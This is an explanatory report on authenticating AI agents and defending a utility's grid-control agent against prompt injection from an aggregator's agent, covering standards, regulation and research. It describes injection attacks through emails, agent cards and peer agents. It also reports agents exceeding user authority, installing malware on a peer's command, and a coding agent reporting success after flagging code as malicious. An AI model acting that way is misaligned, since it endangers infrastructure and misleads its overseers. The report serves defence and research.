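Neither standard covers most rooftop solar. NERC's rules generally apply to equipment at 100 kilovolts and above and exclude local distribution. A US distribution utility could therefore connect its control agent to an aggregator's without drawing a CIP-005 perimeter around either one, although state regulators may have their own requirements.

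The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first pipeline directives in 2021, after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line. Operators must divide their systems into zones, control the traffic between them, and be able to keep OT running safely if the office network is compromised. They must also monitor for intrusions and submit a security plan for TSA's approval. TSA has renewed the directives repeatedly and proposed a permanent regulation in November 2024.

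Federal requirements for water utilities are much lighter. The 2018 water act requires the systems it covers to assess risks, including risks to their electronic and automated systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. Every five years, they must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have reviewed the assessment and the plan. The act does not require any particular network boundary. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued. The law can therefore require less protection at the network boundary for a town's pump than for a large pipeline, even if both use the same PLC.

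NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers energy, drinking water and waste water. The electricity businesses it lists include aggregators, so a large enough aggregator would have duties of its own. Covered organisations must manage risks, including supplier risks, as well as control access to their systems and send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

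The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must arrange for human oversight of high-risk systems and protect those systems against manipulation. The act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. That description might cover an agent that prevents overloads but not one that schedules solar exports. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category to December 2027 at the latest, so the start date depends on that amendment.

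Voluntary standards can also become a way to comply with the law. According to iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a 2026 European draft would align the part of IEC 62443 on components with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

### Rules on the content of a permitted message

Suppose the utility follows all of these texts. The aggregator's certificate is valid, the message arrives unaltered over a permitted conduit, and the log records its arrival. The control agent then reads a request to lift the export limits and a note saying that verification is unnecessary. The message has satisfied the rules on connections, identities and protocols, but the note can still influence the model.

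One clause of IEC 62443 comes close to excluding the aggregator's message. Part 3-3 requires a control system to be able to block general-purpose messages between people, such as email and social media posts, when they come from outside. At security levels 3 and 4, it must be able to block both sending and receiving. The aggregator's message is much like an email and carries some of the same risks, but its sender and recipient are both programs, so an auditor who reads the clause literally would not apply it. The contents list in ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) shows that the European draft amendment includes changes to the matching clause for components, so the drafters could address messages between agents there.

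The AI Act goes further than the network rules because it requires protection against inputs designed to make a high-risk system make mistakes. That wording could cover prompt injection, but the Act leaves the choice of method to the provider and to technical standards.

A security engineer might argue that existing requirements for input validation (checking data before a program uses it) and least privilege already cover the problem. MITRE ATT&CK's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, recommends that control software check the format and content of all inputs against the intended operating range. It also recommends that the field controller enforce the same limits, and that an invalid value lead to a safe setting and an alert. The entry links this advice to specific requirements in IEC 62443 and in NIST's general catalogue of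 controls. NIST's catalogue also recommends screening inputs before they reach an interpreter, so that the interpreter does not treat their content as commands. The failure this prevents is much like prompt injection, although NIST had conventional software in mind.

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its task requires. Under this rule, a control agent whose job is to adjust export limits would be unable to open a breaker, even if it were misled.

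The reply is strongest for the commands the agent sends. A limit is a number, and a controller can reject 500 kilowatts for a house whose inverter can deliver only 10. But checking each number separately can miss a harmful combination. Suppose the agent raises the limits of 2,000 homes from 2 to 10 kilowatts. Every new value is within range, but together they allow another 16 megawatts onto lines that are already close to capacity. Least privilege does not prevent this either, since raising limits is the agent's job. A utility would need a check that takes the state of the lines into account.

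The reply is weaker for the text that goes into the control agent. Validation compares an input with a specification, and no one has a specification of what an honest paragraph may mean. A strict auditor could therefore conclude that the utility must keep free text away from the control agent. A lenient one could accept a check that the field contains only ordinary characters and stays under a maximum length, which the aggregator's note would pass.

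## How a receiving agent can verify who sent a message

According to the aggregator's note, verification is unnecessary, and a control agent that accepts free text might act on that claim. The utility can avoid this risk by checking the sender in ordinary software before the language model reads the message. Methods for doing this are older than language models, and several groups are now adapting them to AI agents. The utility can use them to answer its second question, which is who sent the message and what that sender may ask for.

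### Checking the sender

The checks start with a key pair, two large numbers that software generates together. The aggregator's agent keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a message, its software calculates a signature from the message and the private key. The utility's software then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If anyone changes a single digit of the requested limit, the check fails, and only the holder of the private key can produce a new signature that passes. Online banking and email rely on the same kind of mathematics, according to CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024). A powerful enough quantum computer could break many of today's signature methods, which matters for equipment that will stay in service for 20 years.

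The language model should never hold the private key that signs an agent's messages. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes this a requirement. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. If the software around the model does the signing, an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal the key, but the model can still write a harmful message for that software to sign.

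A public key is a number that doesn't show whose it is, so the utility also needs a certificate. This is a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular name until a set date. It comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that the utility trusts to check who holds each key. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues propose giving each agent exactly one identifier and a credential that expires soon, so that a thief has little time to use a stolen one. Before issuing or renewing the credential, the issuer can examine the agent's software and the computer it runs on. They reject fixed API keys, which work like long passwords for programs, because anyone who copies one can use it.

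The next check uses mutual Transport Layer Security (TLS) to verify both ends of the connection. TLS is the protocol that protects most web traffic. Ordinarily only the website presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both ends present one and prove that they hold the matching private key. However, many plants route outside traffic through a gateway, which ends the aggregator's TLS connection and opens a new one to the control agent. The new connection verifies only the gateway, so the control agent must rely on the gateway to identify the original sender.

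A signature on the message itself avoids this problem because it travels with the text through every gateway. It is also better evidence of who sent the message. The utility could not have forged the aggregator's signature without the aggregator's private key, but it could have invented any request in its own log, because both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect its data.

A signature does not show that a message is new. Suppose the aggregator makes a legitimate request for higher limits on a cloudy morning, and an intruder at a gateway copies it and sends it again on a bright afternoon. The signature is still valid. To prevent such replays, the sender's software signs each message together with the time and a random number that it never reuses. The utility rejects any message more than, say, two minutes old, and any whose number it has already seen in that time. Software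 also resends messages for innocent reasons, such as a lost reply, so the utility should answer a repeat with its earlier decision and not act twice.

The last check is to look up the sender in a registry of the agents that the utility deals with and the role of each. Without this check, a stranger could obtain a genuine certificate for a company whose name resembles the aggregator's and pass every other check. The lookup would fail because the utility never registered that company. ASD's ACSC and its partners call a version of this trick agent squatting. The utility also uses the registry to cancel stolen keys.

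### What a verified sender may ask for

Authorisation often depends on an access token, a short digital record of what its holder may do. Most of the agent proposals use OAuth, a standard that many websites already use to let one service act for a user at another. In OAuth, an authorisation server checks who is asking and then issues the token. The utility could run such a server and give the aggregator's agent a token like this one:

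| Part of the token | In the solar example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The aggregator's agent, identified by its public key | Another program using a stolen copy |
| Recipient | The utility's control agent | Use of the same token at another utility |
| Permission | Request a change to export limits | A request to open a breaker |
| Range | 200 listed units, up to 5 kilowatts each | A request about another company's customers |
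| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Use of the token the next day |

Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels, too coarse to express the range in this table. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that can express it. The article also warns about long-lived bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. If a token is tied to the holder's key, as in the first row, a thief can't use it without that key.

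The utility needs to repeat the check for every request. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that receives broad access at startup and keeps relying on that initial authorization. When an intruder takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, the agent makes sensitive account changes that should each have required a new check.

### On whose behalf an agent acts

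Several parties may be involved in sending one message. For example, a household lets an aggregator manage its inverter, the aggregator's planning agent decides to ask for more export, and a messaging agent writes to the utility. A delegation chain records these steps. Each step should narrow the permission, so an agent with authority over 200 units could give a helper authority over 20 but not over 2,000.

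OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, is one way to record this. The token names the party whose authority is being used (the subject) and the agent using it (the actor). It can also list earlier actors, but under the standard, recipients should not use those names to decide on access. The full chain is therefore more useful to someone investigating afterwards than to the utility when it decides whether to grant access.

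Delegation also helps with the confused deputy problem. If the control agent writes to the limit server only under its own authority, the server handles the request as coming from a trusted program that may change any limit. If the control agent instead uses a token that names the aggregator as subject and itself as actor, the server can refuse to change limits for units that the aggregator does not manage. This is close to Hardy's solution for the compiler.

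The control agent should not forward the token it received from the aggregator to the limit server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which covers permissions, forbids servers from accepting or passing on tokens meant for anyone else. The control agent would have to request a new token for the limit server.

Verifying a sender is easier inside one company than between two. Fisher and Galluzzo mention transaction tokens, which carry the details of a request through a series of services and agents, but these tokens are designed for a single trust domain (systems under one administration). Sarker (2026), in another IETF draft, points out that neither MCP nor A2A defines delegation chains that a recipient can verify cryptographically. The aggregator and the utility would have to agree on a format themselves.

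### How far the main proposals have got

The proposals overlap, since nearly all of them reuse OAuth and certificates, but they differ in what a recipient can prove with them.

| Proposal | What a recipient can prove | Who runs the registry | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A signed agent cards | The holder of a certain key signed this description of an agent, and no one has altered it since | No standard registry, so each company keeps its own list | Version 1.0 in use since March 2026 |
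| MCP authorisation | An authorisation server issued this token for this recipient and these permissions | Each authorisation server keeps its own records of clients | Published and revised in July 2026, but optional |
| OpenID Foundation's work on agents | Nothing by itself, as it consists of analysis and advice | No one | White paper and a discussion group |
| NIST's agent identity project | Nothing yet | No one | Planned, and still collecting comments in November |
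| IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues | A named agent controls a certain key | The operator of each trust domain | Adopted by a working group, but not a standard |

A2A is the proposal closest to the aggregator's case, because it lets one agent hand a task to another company's agent. Google released it in April 2025, and it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Each A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, skills, network address and login method (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

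The card is itself a message from outside. Ghumare cites two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the wrong agent. In the other, the card's descriptions contain a prompt injection. A recipient that checks signatures against the right company's key will detect the changed address, but not an injection that the card's real owner wrote and signed. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature doesn't show whether the organisation behind the key can be trusted with work.

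According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 of A2A also requires an authorisation check on every operation, so one company's agent cannot list or cancel another's tasks. If an agent lacks a permission partway through, it can pause the task and request the permission. Pausing does not itself grant the permission, and permission obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages.

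MCP connects agents to tools, but a utility could offer "request a limit change" as a tool that the aggregator's agent may call. Authorisation is optional in MCP. If a server supports it, every request over the web must carry a token, and the server must verify that the token was meant for that server. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new concepts. Several of the changes help a client confirm which authorisation server it is dealing with, which matters more when the client works with many companies.

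The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, includes sections on repeated delegation between agents and on identity management as a safety system for agents that control physical equipment. The work belongs to a community group, which the foundation's *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI* describes as a place to discuss proposals freely. In March 2026, the same group answered a NIST request for advice on agent security (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). None of this work is a specification, so a utility could not buy a product that conforms to it.

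In the concept paper that began NIST's project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to show in a laboratory how existing standards can identify agents, limit them and record what they do. They also aim to track where an agent's inputs came from and use that in decisions about its actions, which would be valuable to a control agent. But the project will start with agents inside one enterprise and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". The first results will probably not cover the utility's hardest case, an agent run by an aggregator under contract, because that agent is external even if it may not count as untrusted.

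The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which still describes the project as planned. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, was still inviting comments in mid-November. (SI stands for super intelligence, which the page now uses in place of AI.)

The IETF has moved a little further. By September 2026, its working group on identities for software had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The draft mostly explains how to combine existing standards, so a utility could follow much of it today. Agreement on how agents should talk to each other is further off. At a July meeting in Vienna, the IETF discussed whether to form a working group on agent protocols, and *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026)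 records only a non-binding show of hands.

### The agencies' advice of May 2026

ASD's ACSC and partner government agencies have issued guidance on AI agents without waiting for these standards, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance advises developers to make each agent a distinct principal, an identity with its own keys or certificates. Agents should never share a key, because the log could not then show which one acted. Agents should use mutual TLS for every call to one another and to other services. The operator should keep a trusted registry, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key that is not on it.

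The agencies recommend stricter checks for privileged calls. An agent should supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before each one, and a central service should approve or deny each request. Authorised commands should carry signatures. Agents should delegate their permissions only if the grant expires and is recorded.

The agencies' advice to use mutual TLS is stronger than one of the reasons they give for it, which is "to ensure non-repudiation". Non-repudiation means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. TLS alone cannot ensure this, because both ends share the keys that protect the data. Signing commands, which is also recommended, can ensure it if the utility keeps the signed originals.

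The guidance covers office IT and refers readers to the December 2025 principles for OT. It restricts agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, however well they prove their identity. A utility that followed every recommendation about keys would still go against the guidance if it let an agent change export limits on lines close to capacity.

### Authentication in industrial protocols

Some industrial protocols have no way to verify who sent a message. Modbus dates from 1979, and many PLCs still use it. Its original messages have no field for a signature or password, so any computer that can reach the PLC over the network can usually write a new set point. Basic DNP3 has the same weakness.

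With DNP3 Secure Authentication, a field device can challenge the control centre before acting on a command. When the control centre sends a command to start a pump, the device replies with a random number. The control centre runs that number and the command through a keyed hash, a calculation that also uses a secret both sides hold, and sends back the result. The device repeats the calculation and starts the pump only if the results match. An eavesdropper cannot replay a recorded exchange, because the next challenge will contain a different number. This protection does not depend on accurate clocks. The method does not encrypt anything, and because both sides hold the same secret, it cannot prove to an outsider which of them issued a command.

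OPC UA works more like mutual TLS. Each application has its own certificate, and a receiving application normally refuses a new one until an administrator adds it to a list of trusted certificates. The protocol can also identify the person using the application. But engineers can turn all of this off by choosing OPC UA's mode with no security.

The IEC 62351 standards add security to the power industry's protocols. They specify how to run those protocols over TLS, manage keys and assign permissions by role, and one part uses the same kind of challenge as DNP3 Secure Authentication. IEEE 2030.5, the basis of CSIP-AUS, uses TLS with certificates at both ends, so the aggregator's existing link to the utility is better protected than many links inside a plant.

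These protocols identify a device, an application or a user, but have no separate way to identify an AI agent acting for another company. If the control agent sends its commands through the SCADA server, a PLC that checks certificates can identify only the SCADA server, and a PLC that uses basic Modbus cannot reliably identify even that. The last system that can read the delegation chain therefore has to enforce the aggregator's limits and keep the record.

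### Why operators leave authentication off

CISA investigated why adoption of these protections has been slow in *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*, published on 10 February 2026. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), the agency worked with equipment manufacturers and standards bodies and interviewed operators about what encourages them to secure their communications and what stops them. MeriTalk quotes CISA as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed "for over two decades", so availability of the technology is not the main obstacle.

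Cost is one barrier to adopting secure protocols, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that fear of losing availability is another. A certificate that expires unnoticed can stop a working plant, even if the attack it guards against never happens. Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) adds that once a standard is finished, operators bear all the cost, complexity and operational risk. It cites Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure, who says that many sites cannot safely add cryptography to existing equipment.

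Operators who can't replace old devices can wrap the devices' traffic by having a gateway authenticate and protect it between parts of the network. Help Net Security notes that the protection stops where the gateway's coverage ends. An intruder between the gateway and the pump could still send the PLC a plain Modbus command.

Better products would reduce the fear of outages. Official buying advice from January 2025, available from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), tells operators to look for certificates that "fail loudly". An expired certificate should set off an alarm without stopping critical processes.

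The agent proposals risk repeating this history because they require far more credentials with much shorter lifetimes. Automatic renewal prevents certificates from expiring because someone forgot to renew them, but it makes the plant depend on the service that issues new ones. The system in the solar example can tolerate an outage of that service fairly well. If the aggregator's agent cannot renew its credential, the utility refuses its requests and the current limits stay in force. If a control agent has to restart a pump before a tank runs dry, the plant would need another way to restart it, such as an operator with manual control.

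### A valid signature on a bad request

Suppose the aggregator's message passes every check: the connection uses mutual TLS, the signature is valid, the message is seconds old, the key is in the registry and the token covers the units. These checks rule out a sender who has neither the aggregator's key nor control of its agent. But the agent could have garbled the morning's telephone call, or an intruder could control it, and in either case it would sign the request with the right key. The checks therefore establish the source of the claim that verification is unnecessary, but not whether the claim is true.

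The agencies recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This helps only a little, because an unmodified agent can still treat a misleading email as true. The utility cannot easily check for such an email, because A2A does not expose the sending agent's memory, tools or plans. Verifying the sender's name could even do harm if it leads the control agent to give the message more weight.

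The aggregator could attach an engineer's signature to the specific request, which would list the units and the new limit. That would catch the error from the garbled telephone call if the engineer reads the list before signing. Fisher and Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex.

Authenticating an agent makes it possible to revoke its access, limit what it can do and assign blame, even though it doesn't prove that the agent has good judgement. If an aggregator's agent starts sending strange requests, the utility can cancel its key and keep working with every other aggregator. This works best if the agent has its own key. If the same certificate also secures the CSIP-AUS link, cancelling it would cut the utility off from the units it is worried about.

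Limits on what a token permits can reduce the damage done before anyone notices a problem. In the earlier calculation, higher limits for 2,000 homes allowed another 16 megawatts onto the lines. The token described above covers 200 units at up to 5 kilowatts each, so a misled agent could add at most 0.6 megawatts if those units started at 2 kilowatts. Bu (2026) argues on an IETF mailing list that a separate component holding the credentials can enforce narrow rules of its own even after a prompt injection has misled the part of the agent that makes plans.

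A signed request shows which company's agent asked for the change, so a contract can make that company pay for the consequences. That liability gives the aggregator a reason to secure its agent over time, but it does not protect the lines when a harmful request arrives.

The reply is correct but incomplete. A utility must be able to identify senders to use any of these remedies, but it sets the token's limits in advance, without knowing what state the grid will be in when a request arrives. An extra 0.6 megawatts may be harmless on most afternoons but overload a line that has only 0.3 megawatts to spare.

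## Why a message from another agent can steer a language model

A valid signature shows which agent sent the aggregator's note, but the control agent's model still has to read the note. The utility's fourth question is whether the text will steer the model. It can, because a language model receives its operator's instructions and an outsider's message in the same form.

### One sequence for instructions and messages

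A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. The software around the control agent joins the operator's standing instructions, the latest readings and the aggregator's message into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part begins. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The same process produces a command to change an export limit.

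Any token in the sequence can affect the model's output, and the markers that separate the operator's part from the rest are also tokens. Developers train models to obey the operator's part and treat the rest as information, for example by rewarding answers that ignore instructions planted in a document. This training makes the model less likely to obey a planted instruction but doesn't rule it out. It might cut the chance that the model obeys a certain note from 30% to 1%, and the chance may be higher for a note with different wording.

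Databases can separate commands from data more firmly than language models do. Many programs once built database commands by pasting in whatever a customer had typed, so a customer could type something that the database would run as a command. The usual remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends a command with placeholders, such as "set the limit of unit A to B", and the database fixes the command's structure before it fills in A and B. Whatever text someone enters in place of A, even a command, the database only looks for a unit with that name.

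A language model has no equivalent of A and B. A complete separation would also be of little use here, because the utility wants the aggregator's message to influence what the agent does. The note that verification is unnecessary is a claim rather than an instruction, and the agent might be right to act on it if the utility's own engineer had already checked the request.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested whether existing defences can deal with claims like this. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause was a false claim that the recipient's AI assistant already had authority to reply. In the other, it was only a statement that an automated reply would be fine. Two filters that Meta released to detect injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale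 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Training a model to resist injection did no better. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority, and a version with extra training to resist injection replied to 88.2%. Without the false claim, the rates were still 49.8% and 85.1%, so the main problem was that the models did not respect the limits of the user's request. Yet neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 human-written injections of a more conventional kind. A defence can therefore work well against planted instructions without stopping an agent from overstepping its authority.

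### Commands from a peer agent

Models may also treat a command differently when another agent sends it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models available by July 2025. Each model ran an agent that could use a computer's terminal, and an attack succeeded if the agent installed malware. The table compares the share of vulnerable models in an early version of the paper and in the latest one.

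| How the command reached the agent | Early version, 17 models | Latest version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| In a direct request | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| In a document that the agent retrieved | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| From another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

The latest version counts a model as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 attempts succeeds (six prompts, each run up to three times). This makes the attacker's task fairly easy, so the higher figures do not show that models got worse. In both versions, the most effective route of attack was through a peer agent. Three models refused the command when they found it in a document but ran it when a peer passed it on.

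The experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The receiving agent's sole job was to carry out what the calling agent sent, so it was doing what its designers had asked when it obeyed. The calling agent also sent the command without the pushy wording that accompanied it on the other routes, and that wording may have made some models suspicious.

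The attack's success also depended on the agent's tools. The researchers repeated the test on three models with a tool meant only to check a network connection. The peer attack failed on all three because the receiving agent took the network address from the message and dropped the rest. Attacks through direct requests and retrieved documents still worked, and the peer attack succeeded again when the agent had a more versatile tool. A control agent may need only a tool that sets export limits, though a misled agent could still use it to set a wrong limit.

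A message can also gain authority as it passes between agents. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied systems in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to specialists, such as one that browses the web and one that runs code. They planted text on a web page. The browsing agent included the text in its report, the coordinator trusted the report, and the system ran the attacker's program. The researchers call this a confused deputy problem, like that of Hardy's compiler.

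With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the system. Ordinary injections, which target a single agent, succeeded in at most 1%. When a user openly asked the GPT-4o systems to run malicious code, they refused 72% of the time and never ran it. With the other three models, the attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 100%. In several runs the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the coordinator, which then told it to run the program.

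A utility could introduce this weakness inside its own trust boundary. If one of its agents summarized the aggregator's messages for the control agent, the control agent would receive the claim about verification from a trusted agent, possibly with no sign that an outsider had made it. Designs that separate reading from acting therefore have to restrict what the reading agent can pass on.

### The costs of trust and suspicion

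Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the effect of trust in 1,488 conversations between two agents. One agent held sensitive information and the other needed help with a task. In one scenario, an agent asked for an access code to repair part of a submarine. The researchers set the level of trust and counted how often the agent with the sensitive information disclosed more than the task required.

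| Model | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 71% |

Part of the increase comes from the experiment's design, because the trust setting controlled how strictly the agent checked requests and how much detail it gave. A higher setting was therefore likely to produce more disclosure. The experiment measured disclosure, not obedience to commands. The differences between scenarios are more useful to a utility. Agents disclosed too much in 41% of conversations about emergencies or requests outside the original task, but in only 20% of those with an impersonator, whose malicious requests were easier to recognise. A plausible emergency may therefore be harder for an agent to handle than an obvious fraud, and a utility cannot ignore emergencies.

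An agent can also treat permission for one action as permission for another, even without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads, each with one task the user had authorised and one message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a rule that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Operators can therefore gain a lot by stating limits explicitly, at least when nobody is trying to get around them.

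Experience with a sender also helps. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond its authority when it had no history with the sender, but 7.0% after a series of legitimate requests. The improvement was smaller for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. An aggregator and a utility would build up such a history over months, but an intruder could shape the early part of it to make a later request look normal.

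Making agents more suspicious helps them resist malicious messages, but it has a drawback. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a research laboratory with seven agents and sent one of them a message meant to make the group damage the laboratory. Without a defence, the group avoided the damage in 76.7% of runs, on average across five OpenAI models from 2024. General instructions to beware of malicious messages raised this to about 87%.

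The researchers then tried requests that were unusual but harmless. Agents accepted 87.1% of them without the safety instructions, 52.3% when told to be wary, and 60.7% when also told to warn other agents. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o avoided the damage in every run with either set of instructions, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% or less.

Giving agents a false memory of correctly handling a malicious message worked better. The more effective of two versions raised safety to 90.0% and left acceptance of harmless requests at 87.6%. Peigné and colleagues used simple attacks, so the method might fail against a more skilled attacker. Utilities would still benefit from copying their test of harmless requests, because a control agent is most useful for unusual messages, and one that rejects half of them offers little in return for its risks.

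### Injection rates in late 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are old. A newer test, *INFUSE* (2026), covers indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious text is in something the agent reads instead of coming from its user. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded as judged by a language model, and 15.4% as judged by fixed rules. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so this result is not evidence of robustness.

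*INFUSE* counts successful runs, while Lupinacci and colleagues count models that failed at least once, so the gap between the 12.6% and the 83% to 100% in the malware tests is not evidence that the problem has mostly gone away. If each attempt against GPT-5.4 had an independent 12.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 18 attempts would be 1 − 0.874¹⁸, or about 91%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a model with a much lower attack success rate per attempt could still count as vulnerable under Lupinacci and colleagues' rule.

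Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty across the field. Their review, *SoK*, covers 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, including 44 that are mainly evaluations. They warn that a 60% success rate in one benchmark may measure a different event from 60% in another, so no one can rank or average the results.

The attacker's effort makes an even larger difference. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write emails meant to make an assistant reply without permission, and let it revise them after each failure. The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 unless the table names another model.

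| What the attacker did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sent an email from the original set, without revision | 0.67% |
| Sent the attacking model's first email | 61.4% |
| Made three separate attempts, each with up to 15 emails | 96.7% |
| Reused the best emails unchanged against GPT-5.4 | 63.3% |
| Reused the best emails unchanged against Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% |

These conditions favoured the attacker. It could see the assistant's standing instructions, which told the assistant to act without asking the user for confirmation. Most of the successful emails contained fabricated evidence of the user's permission, and the assistant could not check it. A utility could catch such forgeries by keeping its own signed record of what its operators have approved.

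*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different attacker. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's behaviour. The only such attack with public, reproducible code had a very low success rate, even against the previous generation of models. The paper's own attacker, at its strongest, still succeeded against the most robust models tested. Every target's resistance fell significantly as the attacker became more capable. A low success rate for published attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly because attackers can also use each new generation of models.

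Developers now use outside testers for this work. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 agent tasks and inserted injections from an attacker it had trained on a range of real techniques. It trained the attacker against Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing different models. Gray Swan inserted text only in places that an outsider could reasonably reach and that could hold an injection of any length. A free-text channel from a compromised aggregator meets both conditions, but a field that holds one number is too short.

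The evidence suggests that newer models often resist a single, fixed attack well, but a persistent and capable attacker is still likely to succeed. A utility choosing a model should ask what kind of attacker the tests used, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether it could see the results.

### Whether the weakness is permanent

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better models will not completely solve the problem. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and on what authority it is shared. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can supply a false detail, such as an approval that never happened, that would make the action proper if it were true.

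An agent has to act on some claims that it cannot verify, an attacker can make the same claims, and the right action depends on whether they are true. Suppose the control agent has identical evidence on two afternoons, after all its checks. On one, an engineer has approved the aggregator's request, and on the other, an intruder has invented the approval. The agent cannot tell the two afternoons apart, so the probability *p* that it lifts the limits must be the same on both.

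The probability of carrying out the attack is *p*, and the probability of refusing the honest request is 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An agent that lifts the limits 30% of the time will carry out 30% of such attacks and refuse 70% of such honest requests. An agent that always responds to the same evidence in the same way will either carry out every such attack or refuse every such honest request.

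The proof is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only where two such cases exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it does not show they exist in every deployment. It is also not specific to language models, since a human operator with the same evidence would face the same choice. A new design might one day separate instructions from data, but the agent would still lack the same evidence.

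Granting an attacker's request can do more harm than refusing an honest one. If an overload would do 100 times as much harm as granting an honest request would do good, the utility should lift the limits only when the chance of an attack is below about 1%. Without good evidence that the chance is that low, it can refuse every unverified request and accept the lost solar exports.

The best reply to the argument is verification. If the agent can use a trusted check to find out whether the engineer approved the request, it can tell the two afternoons apart and the theorem does not apply to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this but respond that attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each check covers only some of them. This is a serious problem for an email assistant, which deals with almost any subject, but less so for a utility deciding on export limits, because only a few facts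 matter and the utility can measure the load on its lines itself.

Their response is more convincing when a request is unusual. For example, an aggregator's agent might report that a crew is working beside a damaged cable and ask the utility to cut the power at once. The utility may have no quick way to check the report, and either cutting the power or leaving it on could be deadly if it is the wrong choice.

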